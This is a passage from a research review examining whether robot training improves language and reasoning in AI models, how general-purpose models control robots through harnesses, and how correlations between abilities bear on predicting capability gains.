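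On SimplerEnv, the source of the training data can matter more than the policy. X-VLA, a 900-million-parameter policy with broad training, scored 95.8%. A separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, trained on 120 simulated demonstrations recorded in conditions very close to the test, scored almost the same, at 94.8%.

Small differences between leading policies are often uninformative too. Only 19.8% of the claimed improvements over the previous best result on LIBERO were large enough to be provably statistically significant from the published averages. The rest may be real, but rankings based on such small gaps could easily change if the test were repeated.

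Most of these problems lower the correlations between benchmarks, because a policy can gain on one test in ways that don't help on another. Selective reporting raises them. Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their policies for each, so a new policy almost always appears to be the best on all of them. They therefore reject published rankings as a way to check whether benchmarks agree. Yang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by running the LIBERO and SimplerEnv tests themselves, but they still relied on copies of the policies that developers had fine-tuned.

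Jiang and colleagues say a better test would be to train many policies on the same demonstrations and try them on a large, representative set of real tasks. They consider this impractical because there is no agreed set of tasks and the retraining would cost too much. RoboColosseum comes closer to this test by using shared demonstrations, but five policies are too few to measure how closely different skills are related.

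## Does learning to act improve language and reasoning?

Robot training clearly helps with other physical tasks. According to the theory of embodied cognition, abstract thought reuses sensorimotor knowledge. If so, a model that learns to act should also get better at language, mathematics or code. Researchers have tested models on these skills before and after training them to act. The first large system tested this way lost much of its language ability.

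### PaLM-E's lost language

PaLM-E, the Google model that plans a robot's steps in text, came in several sizes, each built around a text-only PaLM model. In *PaLM-E* (2023), Danny Driess and colleagues gave 21 language tests to three versions and to the original PaLM models they were built around. Four tests require the model to generate an answer, for example to a trivia question. The other 17 test understanding, mostly by multiple choice. The table gives average scores.

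| Parameters in PaLM-E | Generation, before | Generation, after | Understanding, before | Understanding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 32.4 | 4.1 | 64.7 | 55.0 |
| 84 billion | 47.8 | 18.4 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| 562 billion | 53.8 | 51.7 | 78.2 | 78.5 |

The smallest version lost 87% of its generation score, while the largest lost only 4%. Understanding scores fell less, though multiple-choice tests hide some losses because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Some of the damage may be to how the model responds rather than to what it knows. The smallest version's score at supplying the last word of a passage fell from 57.8% to 1.4%, which is hard to explain by forgotten facts alone.

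Robot data may not be the main cause of the lost language ability. It made up only 8.9% of the training mixture. Plain text made up 0.5%, and nearly all the rest paired images with text. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the parts that feed images into it, the model lost no language ability but sometimes struggled with robot tasks.

The losses also made language ability depend more on model size. The largest model's generation score was 1.7 times the smallest's before this training and nearly 13 times afterwards. If larger models are also better at robot tasks, such training could strengthen the correlation between language and robot skills across model sizes, even though it damages language ability.

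### Practice in a simulated household

A language model can also learn from physical experience converted into text. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected such experience in VirtualHome, a simulated home. A planning program searched for ways to do chores, earning two points for each part of the goal it achieved and losing 0.1 points for each step. Separately, simulated people wandered at random while the software recorded where every object went.

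The researchers fine-tuned four language models on these records. The models learned to write plans, name the activity behind a plan, count the objects in a place and trace an object's route through the house. These are some of the scores, out of 100, for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 30.4 | 67.0 |
| Tracing an object's route | 33.9 | 98.7 |
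| Choosing the object a chore requires | 77.8 | 85.4 |
| Listing what someone is holding | 34.7 | 85.0 |
| Working out the order of events | 37.0 | 59.4 |
| Judging relative positions | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Finding an object by combining two facts | 40.5 | 26.1 |

Most of the gains concern objects, places and events. The fall in the last row is surprising, because that test closely resembles the training. Some learning also transferred between the training tasks. When the researchers left counting out of the smallest model's training, its counting score still rose from 22.7% to 35.1%.

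GPT-J kept its general language ability, with perplexity on ordinary text rising by only 2.7% and results on several standard language tests at least as good as before. This required deliberate protection; after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, its score for choosing household objects fell to 51.3.

Xiang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that matter for old tasks. Training minimises

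new task's error + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to the old tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, a parameter w should be 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. With the penalty, it settles at 1/(1 + λF). This is 0.8 if λF is 0.25, but only 0.2 if λF is 4, so an important parameter barely moves and the new task has to rely on others.

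The language models in this study were trained on descriptions of actions that a planner or a random process had chosen, and never chose actions themselves. The study also had no comparison group trained on ordinary writing about housework. Simulated experience was useful training data, but the study can't show that having a body made it useful.

### Why robot training erodes language

One cause of erosion is the ordinary forgetting described earlier. Motor commands are also very unlike web text, so learning to produce them can require large changes to the model.

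The design of many VLAs adds a third cause. Kadam and Parsa note that attaching an untrained action expert to a vision-language model can damage the model's knowledge and slow training. The action expert starts with random parameters, and training adjusts both networks in response to its errors.

A tiny example has one parameter in each. The vision-language model outputs θ, which web training has set to a useful value of 1. The action expert multiplies this by φ, which starts at a random value of −0.5. If the correct movement is 1, the squared error is (φθ − 1)², or 2.25. The gradient for θ is

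2(φθ − 1)φ = 2 × (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 1.5

With a step size of 0.1, θ falls from 1 to 0.85, even though its original value was fine. Anything else that relied on that value will now work less well.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes blocking this signal with a "stop-gradient" operator, sg. The action expert still receives the vision-language model's internal state, because sg passes values forward unchanged (sg(θ) = θ), but training treats the operator's derivative as zero. In the example, θ stays at 1 and only φ changes, first to −0.2 and eventually to 1. *FineART* (2026) derives the same result for a full two-armed robot policy, where the gradient of the action expert's error is exactly zero with respect to every parameter of the vision-language model.

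Protecting the vision-language model matters for control as well as conversation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives the camera images and instruction only through the vision-language model. Any damage to that model therefore affects the action expert too. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a policy for scientific laboratories, reports that unblocked gradients made the model's internal state less reliable for the action expert. The developers used insulation to preserve the policy's ability to follow instructions and recognise rare instruments.

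Developers limit ordinary forgetting by co-training, which keeps images and text in the mixture. Co-training and insulation both seem to count against the embodied theory, though insulation does so less than it first appears. If learning to move enriched the concepts behind language, the gradients from the two kinds of task would tend to agree, and developers would have little reason to keep them apart. But insulation blocks only the action expert's gradients. The vision-language model still learns to predict movements, which it writes as tokens, the units it also uses for words. According to the original proposal, blocking the gradients makes sense only if the model does this.

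The language model therefore still learns from action, but it avoids corrections that, early in training, mostly reflect the action expert's random starting point. The success of insulation is evidence that these corrections do harm, not that a model can learn nothing from movement. Still, both remedies aim to preserve what a model learned from the web, and the theory predicts much more than preservation.

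### Does the knowledge reach the gripper?

A policy might keep its knowledge without using it to choose actions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RoboSemanticBench* by having a simulated robot answer multiple-choice questions. The robot sees one block for each possible answer and has to use its gripper to move the right one to an answer zone. The blocks' positions and the answers they stand for both change, so a policy can reliably find the right block only by answering the question.

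The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems and general knowledge, each with either four or ten choices. The researchers fine-tuned nine policies on demonstrations and gave each one 500 trials on each of the six tests. To separate knowledge from grasping skill, they calculated

score = (T/P − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where T is the share of trials with the right block, P is the share in which the robot picked up any answer block, and N is the number of choices. Guessing gives 0 and perfect choices give 1. The table shows averages, in percent, for the five policies that picked up a block in more than 90% of trials.

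| Policy | Picked up a block | Right block | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| π0 | 98.4 | 12.7 | −5.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1 | 12.6 | −5.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 11.1 | −7.2 |
| QwenGR00T | 95.1 | 10.7 | −7.1 |
| Perfect grasping with random choices | 100 | 17.5 | 0 |

The policies had learned the movement but rarely used the question. Qwen3-4B, a small text model, solves more than 85% of similar word problems. Some of the results were worse than chance. On general-knowledge questions with ten choices, QwenGR00T picked up a block in 96.8% of trials but succeeded in only 0.6%. A policy that ignored the question would have succeeded nearly 10% of the time, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the result.

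Yu and colleagues then trained a similar policy to write out its reasoning before moving. Average success rose to 16.0%, still no better than chance. In arithmetic trials where this policy picked up the wrong block, the answer in its written reasoning was correct about 90% of the time.

Adding questions about images to the robot training lowered success on all six tests, from an average of 10.7% to 8.2%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that extra practice with robot questions did not improve control. The tests did not include π0.7, which follows unfamiliar instructions much better than π0.5, so newer policies may do better.

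For the policies tested, however, skill at arithmetic would be a weak predictor of success on a physical task that depends on arithmetic. If a policy doesn't use its abstract knowledge to choose its movements, that knowledge can't make abstract and physical scores rise together.

### Learning from games

Video games let a model practise acting on a much larger scale than real robots do. SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, plays three-dimensional games with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, on recordings of human players, with written reasoning and dialogue added to some examples. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on game tasks and questions about the games.

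The agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players in games it had trained on. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%. The paper also compares the agent with its original model on three tests of abstract skill. The figures for these tests are percentages of the original model's score.

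| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0 | −8.4 |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5 | −15.4 |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3 | −19.5 |

The developers call these losses minor, which is fair compared with the losses in PaLM-E's smallest version, but a one-sixth drop in the mathematics score is large. Reinforcement learning partly restored the mathematics score, while the programming and science scores fell further. None of the three skills improved overall, even though the agent had practised navigation, construction and tool use in many worlds.

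Training on simpler games has given a more encouraging result. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on two games. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves on a ten-by-ten board. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. The researchers then tested the model on illustrated mathematics problems, geometry, and arithmetic about scenes of three-dimensional blocks.

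| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, board described only in words | 48.5 | 50.3 | 80.1 |
| Snake, no hints about how to reason | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, random moves as the right answers | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Snake, by imitation | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

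Training on the two games together raised the mathematics average by 2.9 points and the block-scene average by 26.8, but barely changed general visual ability. Random answers produced little benefit, so the model did learn something from the game itself. The training method also mattered, since imitation on the same data badly damaged mathematics and geometry. Imitating long mathematical solutions similarly damaged other skills in Huan and colleagues' text experiment.

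It is less clear that the model learned by acting. Each Snake example was a single board from a game that another program had played, so the task was closer to solving a puzzle than to playing a game in which each move affects what happens next. A written description of the board, without a picture, gave most of the benefit.

GPT-4o wrote the hints, which included instructions such as calculating the distance to each apple. Without them, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. The gain on block scenes did not depend on games, since MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems, scored 79.3 on those scenes. Practice at reasoning step by step about pictures may explain much of the improvement.

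Together with the household study, these results suggest that acting, or reading about action, mainly helps with objects, positions and movement. The gain in mathematics was small, SIMA 2 got worse at code, and general language ability stayed the same at best. This pattern gives little support to the idea that abstract concepts reuse sensorimotor ones.

### Transfer between worlds made of text

If learning to act teaches general skills, an agent trained in one environment should improve in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested in all five. The models received observations and gave commands as text. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the four environments where a model had not trained.

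| Training environment | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, an online shop | +6.29 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +4.69 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft, crafting items from recipes | −0.66 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | +4.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI, moving around a grid | +1.40 | −3.23 |

Transfer was usually positive but small. For example, training on ALFWorld raised the larger model's score on ALFWorld by 65 points but its average score in the other environments by only three. The two environments that most resemble a physical world produced the least transfer in the larger model, so there is no sign that moving around simulated rooms teaches skills that transfer better than those learned from shopping online.

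The larger model's skills transferred worst after training on BabyAI, with its WebShop score falling from 28.59% to 10.25%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. The model came to depend on the list and often failed to produce a valid action in environments without one. The harm therefore came more from the interface than from learning to move around a grid.

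Even this effect changed with model size. In the smaller model, the same training raised the WebShop score from 15.30% to 28.36% but cut the ALFWorld score from 13.19% to 4.50%. If transfer between the same two environments can be positive in one model and negative in another, practice in a shared world will not reliably make skills improve together.

Training on varied tasks seems to help. In *Gym-V* (2026), training on broad categories of visual puzzles improved performance on other categories, while training on geometry transferred least and did some harm. Transfer between multi-turn games was rarer and more fragile. Some training taught a default strategy that worked in one game but failed in another.

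### Learning language with pictures

All of these models had learned language before they learned to act. A child learns both together, from far fewer words. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, imitates the smaller number of words by limiting language models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller version. In 2024 and 2025, it had a multimodal track for models that also learned from images.

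No entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that current designs still struggle to use visual information when learning language. For 2026, the organisers merged the track into the text-only ones, partly because it had attracted too few entries (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). They did the same with a track for models that learn by interacting with a teacher model, where no entry had outperformed the best text-only models.

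Results from the first challenge, in 2023, suggested something similar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that models whose developers could add non-linguistic data tended to do worse overall than models limited to 10 million words. But this was not a controlled comparison, because developers chose their own methods and data.

*Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) describes a more careful test with varying amounts of text and visual input. Images sometimes marginally improved grammar with 10 million words of text, but had no consistent benefit with 100 million. *Looking to Learn* (2025) presents a newer design in which the model adjusts how much it relies on the image for each word. This design achieved competitive results, but two of the benchmarks proved poorly suited to models that learn from images.

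Adding images also changed the text, so the poor results don't show that images are useless. In the organisers' multimodal dataset, captions make up half of the 100 million words, and speech addressed to children drops from 28.4 million words to 15 million. Captions have little grammatical variety, and *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) links some of the losses to fine-tuning on them. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) also warns that the gap between text-only and multimodal models can't be attributed to images alone. Its attempt to close the gap by passing information through the same layers several times did not reliably work.

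Grammar tests may also be a poor way to measure the benefits of grounding, since *Augustinian BabyLM* suggests that visual grounding should matter more for knowing what words refer to and what those things are like. Captioned pictures also don't let a model act, whereas a child who hears "cup" may be holding one, turning it over or spilling the contents. No BabyLM track has tested whether that kind of experience helps with language.

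## How do models without robot training control robots?

Training models to act has done little for their language or reasoning, but models that learned mainly from text, code and images can now control robots, and the strongest beat most robot policies on some tests. If general training can produce physical skill, physical and abstract abilities could become correlated without any embodied training.

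### From a camera image to a movement

A general-purpose model needs a harness to turn its output into movement. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that works much like 3D design software.

1. The harness sends the model camera images, the gripper's position and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer".
2. The model picks a point in the image, such as the drawer's handle, and the harness draws a virtual gripper there.
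3. The model looks at the new picture and shifts or turns the virtual gripper until it seems right. The real robot has not moved yet.
4. The model confirms the target, and an ordinary controller moves the real gripper to it.
5. The harness sends new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or time runs out.

The model only has to decide where the gripper should go. The controller in step 4 then uses a standard calculation called inverse kinematics to find the joint angles that put it there. For an arm with seven joints, that means finding seven angles.

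Other harnesses divide the work differently. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave models from Anthropic and other companies four ways to control a robot. A model could choose each movement itself, write a control program, direct an existing policy, or train a new policy by reinforcement learning.

The choice of harness can change which model scores best. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good policy for a new pinball-like game, in which the model had to keep a ball in the air, but it did relatively poorly when it controlled robots in other ways. A robotics score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and correlations between such scores depend on both.

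### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Berman and colleagues combined most of their tests into a single score. It rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the highest score of any model tested. But when the models controlled a simulated arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of LIBERO's kitchen tasks. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

The researchers gave the models a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects barely helped. A compass reading helped every model control a walking robot. The models seem to have had more trouble working out exactly where things were than deciding what to do.

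Newer versions did not improve at everything. On eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same overall as Opus 4.6. It gained 24 points at noticing and correcting incomplete turns and 11 points at finding its way back to the start. Its score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. Each model had only 100 trials across all eleven tasks, so chance may explain some of these changes.

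*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found a similar gap between programming a robot and controlling it precisely. Opus 4.7 finished four programming tasks on a robot dog, such as connecting to its camera, in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams had taken 181 minutes with help from an older Claude model. But Opus 4.7 couldn't write a program that gently nudged a beach ball back to the starting point.

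### What changed by autumn

Progress was fast over the following months. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, places 39th in Yang and colleagues' ranking of 44 policies. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, places sixth with the same harness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, while the best robot policy scored 42%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model ran at its highest effort setting.

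Hu and colleagues compared small, medium and large models from two companies on six simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, from ten attempts per task.

| Task | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Terra 5.6 | Sol 5.6 | Astra 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a stove | 70 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 40 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 50 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
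| Fit a square nut on a peg | 30 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Arrange blocks as a rainbow | 70 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Balance blocks in a T shape | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Average | 43 | 65 | 85 | 38 | 73 | 100 |

Most models found the right plan for the T shape but placed the blocks too inaccurately, as the shape allows an error of only about 8 mm. Without the virtual gripper, Astra still succeeded in 93% of attempts, while the other models did much worse. With the gripper, Astra also completed 24 of 25 trials on a real mobile robot, where the tasks were folding a towel, wiping a table and pulling a lamp's chain.

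*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reached 83.3% with GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The strongest earlier system used the same model and reached 57.1%, so the gain came from the harness. The best robot policy in the comparison reached 42.9%. Wu and colleagues developed their harness on 20 of the 120 tasks, which may have raised its score. The result may also partly reflect robot training, because the finished design includes a vision-language-action model (VLA).

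Results were much lower on tasks that evaluators made up themselves. RoboColosseum's Open Track included 901 trials in which a general-purpose model and a VLA attempted the same task on the same real robot. Nguyen and colleagues report that the general-purpose model made more progress in 394 trials, the VLA made more in 265, and the rest were ties. On average, the general-purpose models led by 5.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 led the VLAs it faced by 12.1 points and GPT-6 Astra led by 11.0, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5. No system of either kind succeeded in more than 13% of its trials in any category of task.

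### Strengths and weaknesses

General-purpose models have a different profile from robot policies. Yang and colleagues compared the models' RoboDojo scores with the scores predicted from their overall capability. The models scored 12 points higher than predicted on open-ended tasks and 4 points higher on memory tasks, but 7 points lower on precision tasks and 9 points lower on long tasks. For the other policies, these differences were below one point. The analysis included only three general-purpose models and one benchmark, so the pattern needed a separate test.

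Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) examine precision and task length in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*. They gave GPT-6 Astra 510 attempts at 26 simulated household, shop and factory tasks. Astra received one annotated demonstration per task, while eight robot policies had trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the same tasks. OpenWAM-α performed best overall among the robot policies.

| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | OpenWAM-α | Astra's rank among nine |
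|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.7% | 55.3% | 3rd |
| Short | 73.2% | 65.9% | 1st |
| Long | 27.3% | 47.6% | 7th |
| High-precision | 11.3% | 32.5% | 8th |

This confirms both weaknesses that Yang and colleagues found. Because the ranking of general-purpose models and robot policies changes with the type of task, their capabilities should also look less correlated when researchers analyse both kinds together than when they analyse each separately.

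Most precision failures happened at the moment of contact. Astra succeeded in putting a peg in a hole in 20% of attempts. In the rest, it brought the peg to the right place but failed to insert it. Like Astra, the robot policies had only ordinary camera images, but they had learned the final movement from demonstrations.

Astra's low scores on long tasks were partly due to slow feedback, so they don't reflect planning alone. Astra saw the scene again only after each command finished, typically 1.6 seconds later, while π0.5 planned new movements every second. In one task, Astra knocked over or dropped a detergent bottle in 19 of 20 attempts, then used much of its time trying to recover.

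*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined Astra's individual movements on 12 benchmarks. Astra had to state what each movement was meant to achieve, and a second copy of the model judged whether it succeeded. Most failures involved grasping or alignment, and only 0.2% involved the wrong object, category or order. That figure may be too low because it counts only movements that contradicted Astra's stated aim, so it would miss cases where Astra aimed for the wrong object in the first place.

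Astra often recovered from its errors. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement, such as a missed grasp. But attempts with one or two failed movements succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts with none.

### Does the skill lie in seeing or in moving?

Wu and colleagues built their harness by changing one part at a time and keeping the changes that worked. They tested each version in 60 attempts, three at each of 20 tasks.

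| Version of the harness | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting point: joint positions, in chunks of 15 steps | 43.3% |
| Gripper positions, in chunks of eight steps | 58.3% |
| More reasoning before each movement | 65.0% |
| Sharper images | 83.3% |
| Option to plan several movements at once | 90.0% |
| A VLA proposes each movement and the model refines it | 96.7% |

Better images gave the largest single improvement, so Wu and colleagues asked whether Astra's skill comes mainly from judging where things are or from knowing how a robot should move. Several results suggest that it comes mainly from judging where things are.

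In the starting version, Astra often wrote code to calculate the joint angles. When it had to produce the angles without inverse kinematics, success fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. In the version with eight-step chunks, Astra normally named a target and the harness filled in the path. When Astra had to specify every step of the path, success fell from 58.3% to 40.0%. A VLA learns this kind of detailed movement from demonstrations, but Astra did better when the harness handled it.

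The researchers also asked Astra to estimate where objects were. Its average error fell from 14.1 cm with the least detailed images to 9.1 cm with the sharpest, and its success rate on the robot tasks rose from 65.0% to 83.3%. In failed grasps, the gripper missed its target by 11.0 cm on average, similar to the error in its estimates.

Raising Astra's reasoning setting from medium to high made its position estimates more accurate but lowered its success rate from 58.3% to 51.7%, although a difference of four attempts in 60 could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Astra may do badly without the harness's help because it has difficulty writing accurate lists of numbers, rather than because it lacks knowledge of movement. They tested only grippers at a table, so their results provide little evidence about walking or about hands with several fingers.

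### Combining a general-purpose model with a robot policy

If a general-purpose model is good at locating objects and a robot policy is good at moving, combining them should work better than using either alone. In Wu and colleagues' best version, the VLA proposed a movement and Astra corrected it. This succeeded in only four more of 60 attempts than Astra alone, so the gain is uncertain. How the two were combined mattered more. When Astra could choose at each step between acting itself and handing over to the VLA, it handed over too often, and success dropped from 90.0% to 58.3%.

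EBench gives stronger evidence that the combination helps. Astra alone succeeded in 46.7% of attempts and π0.5 alone in 41.4%, but when Astra could call on π0.5, they succeeded in 53.0%. The policy InternW0-Δ succeeded in 49.2% alone and 56.0% with Astra. Neither combination solved the precision problem, and the robot often dropped objects when Astra took back control.

Weaker models can make a good policy worse when they supervise it. In Anthropic's July tests, every model that supervised MolmoAct, an earlier version of MolmoAct2, did worse on familiar tasks than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview overruled it too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Supervision is most useful when the policy and the model fail on different tasks.

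### Do these models' skills go together?

In VIA's results, general-purpose models that did well on one physical task also tended to do well on the others. All 15 pairs of tasks in the table correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.75. This is close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73 for written benchmarks and to the figure of about 0.7 implied for all 44 robot policies. Correlated physical skills therefore don't seem to require robot training. But Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models of different strengths, which raises the correlations, and six models with ten attempts per task give only a rough estimate.

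To see whether physical skills also go with more abstract ones, we need models tested on both. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 cases. In some cases, the model answers spatial questions about pictures and videos. In others, it marks the part of an object that a person or robot would use, such as a handle. Planning tasks involve household chores, navigation and scientific procedures, and manipulation tasks use simulated robot arms.

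Three of the ten models have publicly released weights and are generally weaker, so the last column of the table leaves them out. The correlations are calculated from the models' average scores.

| Skills compared | All ten models | Seven closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions and planning | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Spatial questions and manipulation | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Planning and manipulation | 0.76 | 0.65 |
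| Marking the usable part and manipulation | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A model's score on spatial questions is a fairly weak predictor of how well it controls a robot. Qwen-Max scored nearly as well as Astra on the questions (68.9% against 69.4%), but it completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks and 9.3% of the manipulation tasks, while Astra completed 80.3% and 41.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at manipulation, at 47.8%, but well behind Astra at planning.

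How well a model marks the usable part of an object is a better predictor of how well it controls a robot. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation, because a model that controls a gripper has to find the exact place to touch. But with only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.99.

These correlations are more consistent than those for Zhang and colleagues' nine VLAs, whose general ability correlated with robot control on only one of three benchmarks. A likely reason is that a general-purpose model uses its existing knowledge directly, while a VLA has to learn a new way to express movement and may lose or ignore some of that knowledge. If so, current robot training methods can weaken the link between abstract and physical skills.

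### Is robot data necessary?

Astra scored 93% in VIA's tests without the virtual gripper, and 90% on Wu and colleagues' 20 tasks before they added a VLA. These results suggest that general training can produce considerable physical skill, and that robot data may not be necessary for it. Robot data can still be useful, since robot policies do better on precise tasks. We also have several reasons to doubt that these models learned without anything like robot experience.

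The most serious problem is that the models' training data are secret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model's training only in general terms. Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* reports that about 100 people at the company are teaching robot arms to do household tasks, though there is no evidence that their recordings were used to train Astra. Web data also contain robot code, research papers and videos of robots at work. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic's progress came from general scaling, not a concerted effort to improve robotics. That makes heavy robot training less likely for Claude, but Claude may still have been trained on some robot data, and their explanation doesn't cover Astra.

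Speed is another limitation. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands a second, while current models need 2.5 to 5 seconds for a single command. They therefore paused the simulator between commands in the balancing tests, but not in the arm tests, because the arm can safely wait. Yao and colleagues also set no limit on Astra's thinking time. VIA can't catch a ball, for example, because the model is too slow. When Wu and colleagues had Astra plan the next movement while the arm was still moving, the success rate fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. The evidence for skill without robot training therefore comes mainly from tests in which nothing changes while the model computes its next command.

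Engineers also supply part of the skill. They choose the cameras, program the inverse kinematics and decide which commands the model can use. As they improved the harness, the same version of Astra went from 43.3% to 90.0% on Wu and colleagues' 20 tasks. On an EBench task that requires two arms to work together, Astra succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts with the single demonstration and in only one without it. But in VIA's tests, a stronger model needed much less help from the interface, so the harness can't explain all of the progress.

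These models have learned from images as well as text. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. This suggests that the newer models had learned to get useful information directly from pictures. So the results don't show that learning from text alone is enough to control a robot.

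General-purpose models may also have practised taking actions by operating computers, and Hu and colleagues designed VIA to reuse that skill. If so, practice in taking actions may matter for physical skill even though having a body does not.

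## Would more correlated abilities make capability gains easier to predict and oversee?

An evaluator who has a new model's scores in mathematics and coding, but not in robot control, can try to estimate the missing score. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how strongly these abilities were correlated in earlier models.

### How much one score reveals about another

Suppose scores on two tests correlate at r across earlier models. If a new model scores one standard deviation above average on the first test, the best simple prediction is that it will score r standard deviations above average on the second. This prediction accounts for r² of the variance in the second score, so its errors have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of the second score.

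When a model's score on one test is used to predict its score on another, the prediction errors are smaller if the correlation (r) between the tests is higher. At r = 0.73, Epoch AI's median for written benchmarks, the standard deviation of the errors is 0.68 times that of the second test's scores, or 6.8 points if those scores have a standard deviation of 10. At r = 0.9, it is 0.44 times, or 4.4 points. If scores are normally distributed, a model one standard deviation above average on the first test has a 14% chance of being below average on the second at r = 0.73, but only a 2% chance at r = 0.9.

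More tests help, but only up to a point. If all tests correlate equally at r, then k of them together predict this share of the variance in another:

R² = kr² / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As k grows, this approaches r, so the remaining spread never falls below √(1 − r).

| Correlation, r | Spread left, one test | Spread left, five tests | Spread left, any number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
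| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The top row uses the correlation between robots in RoboColosseum, excluding the humanoid. A policy's results on one of these robots are almost no help in predicting its results on another. Abstract skills predict physical skills only slightly better. Across seven closed general-purpose models, scores on spatial questions and robot manipulation correlated at 0.47, so predicting manipulation scores from spatial scores still leaves 88% of their spread.

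These figures also hold only if the new model resembles those used to estimate the correlation. If abilities are correlated only because developers work on them together, a change in one developer's priorities can break the pattern without warning.

### Indices and ability profiles

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI. It fits the equation

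score = σ[α(C − D)]

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so their capabilities are three units apart. Once other models' results have fixed a benchmark's difficulty, the equation predicts the score of a model that has never taken it. A lead of one unit gives 73%.

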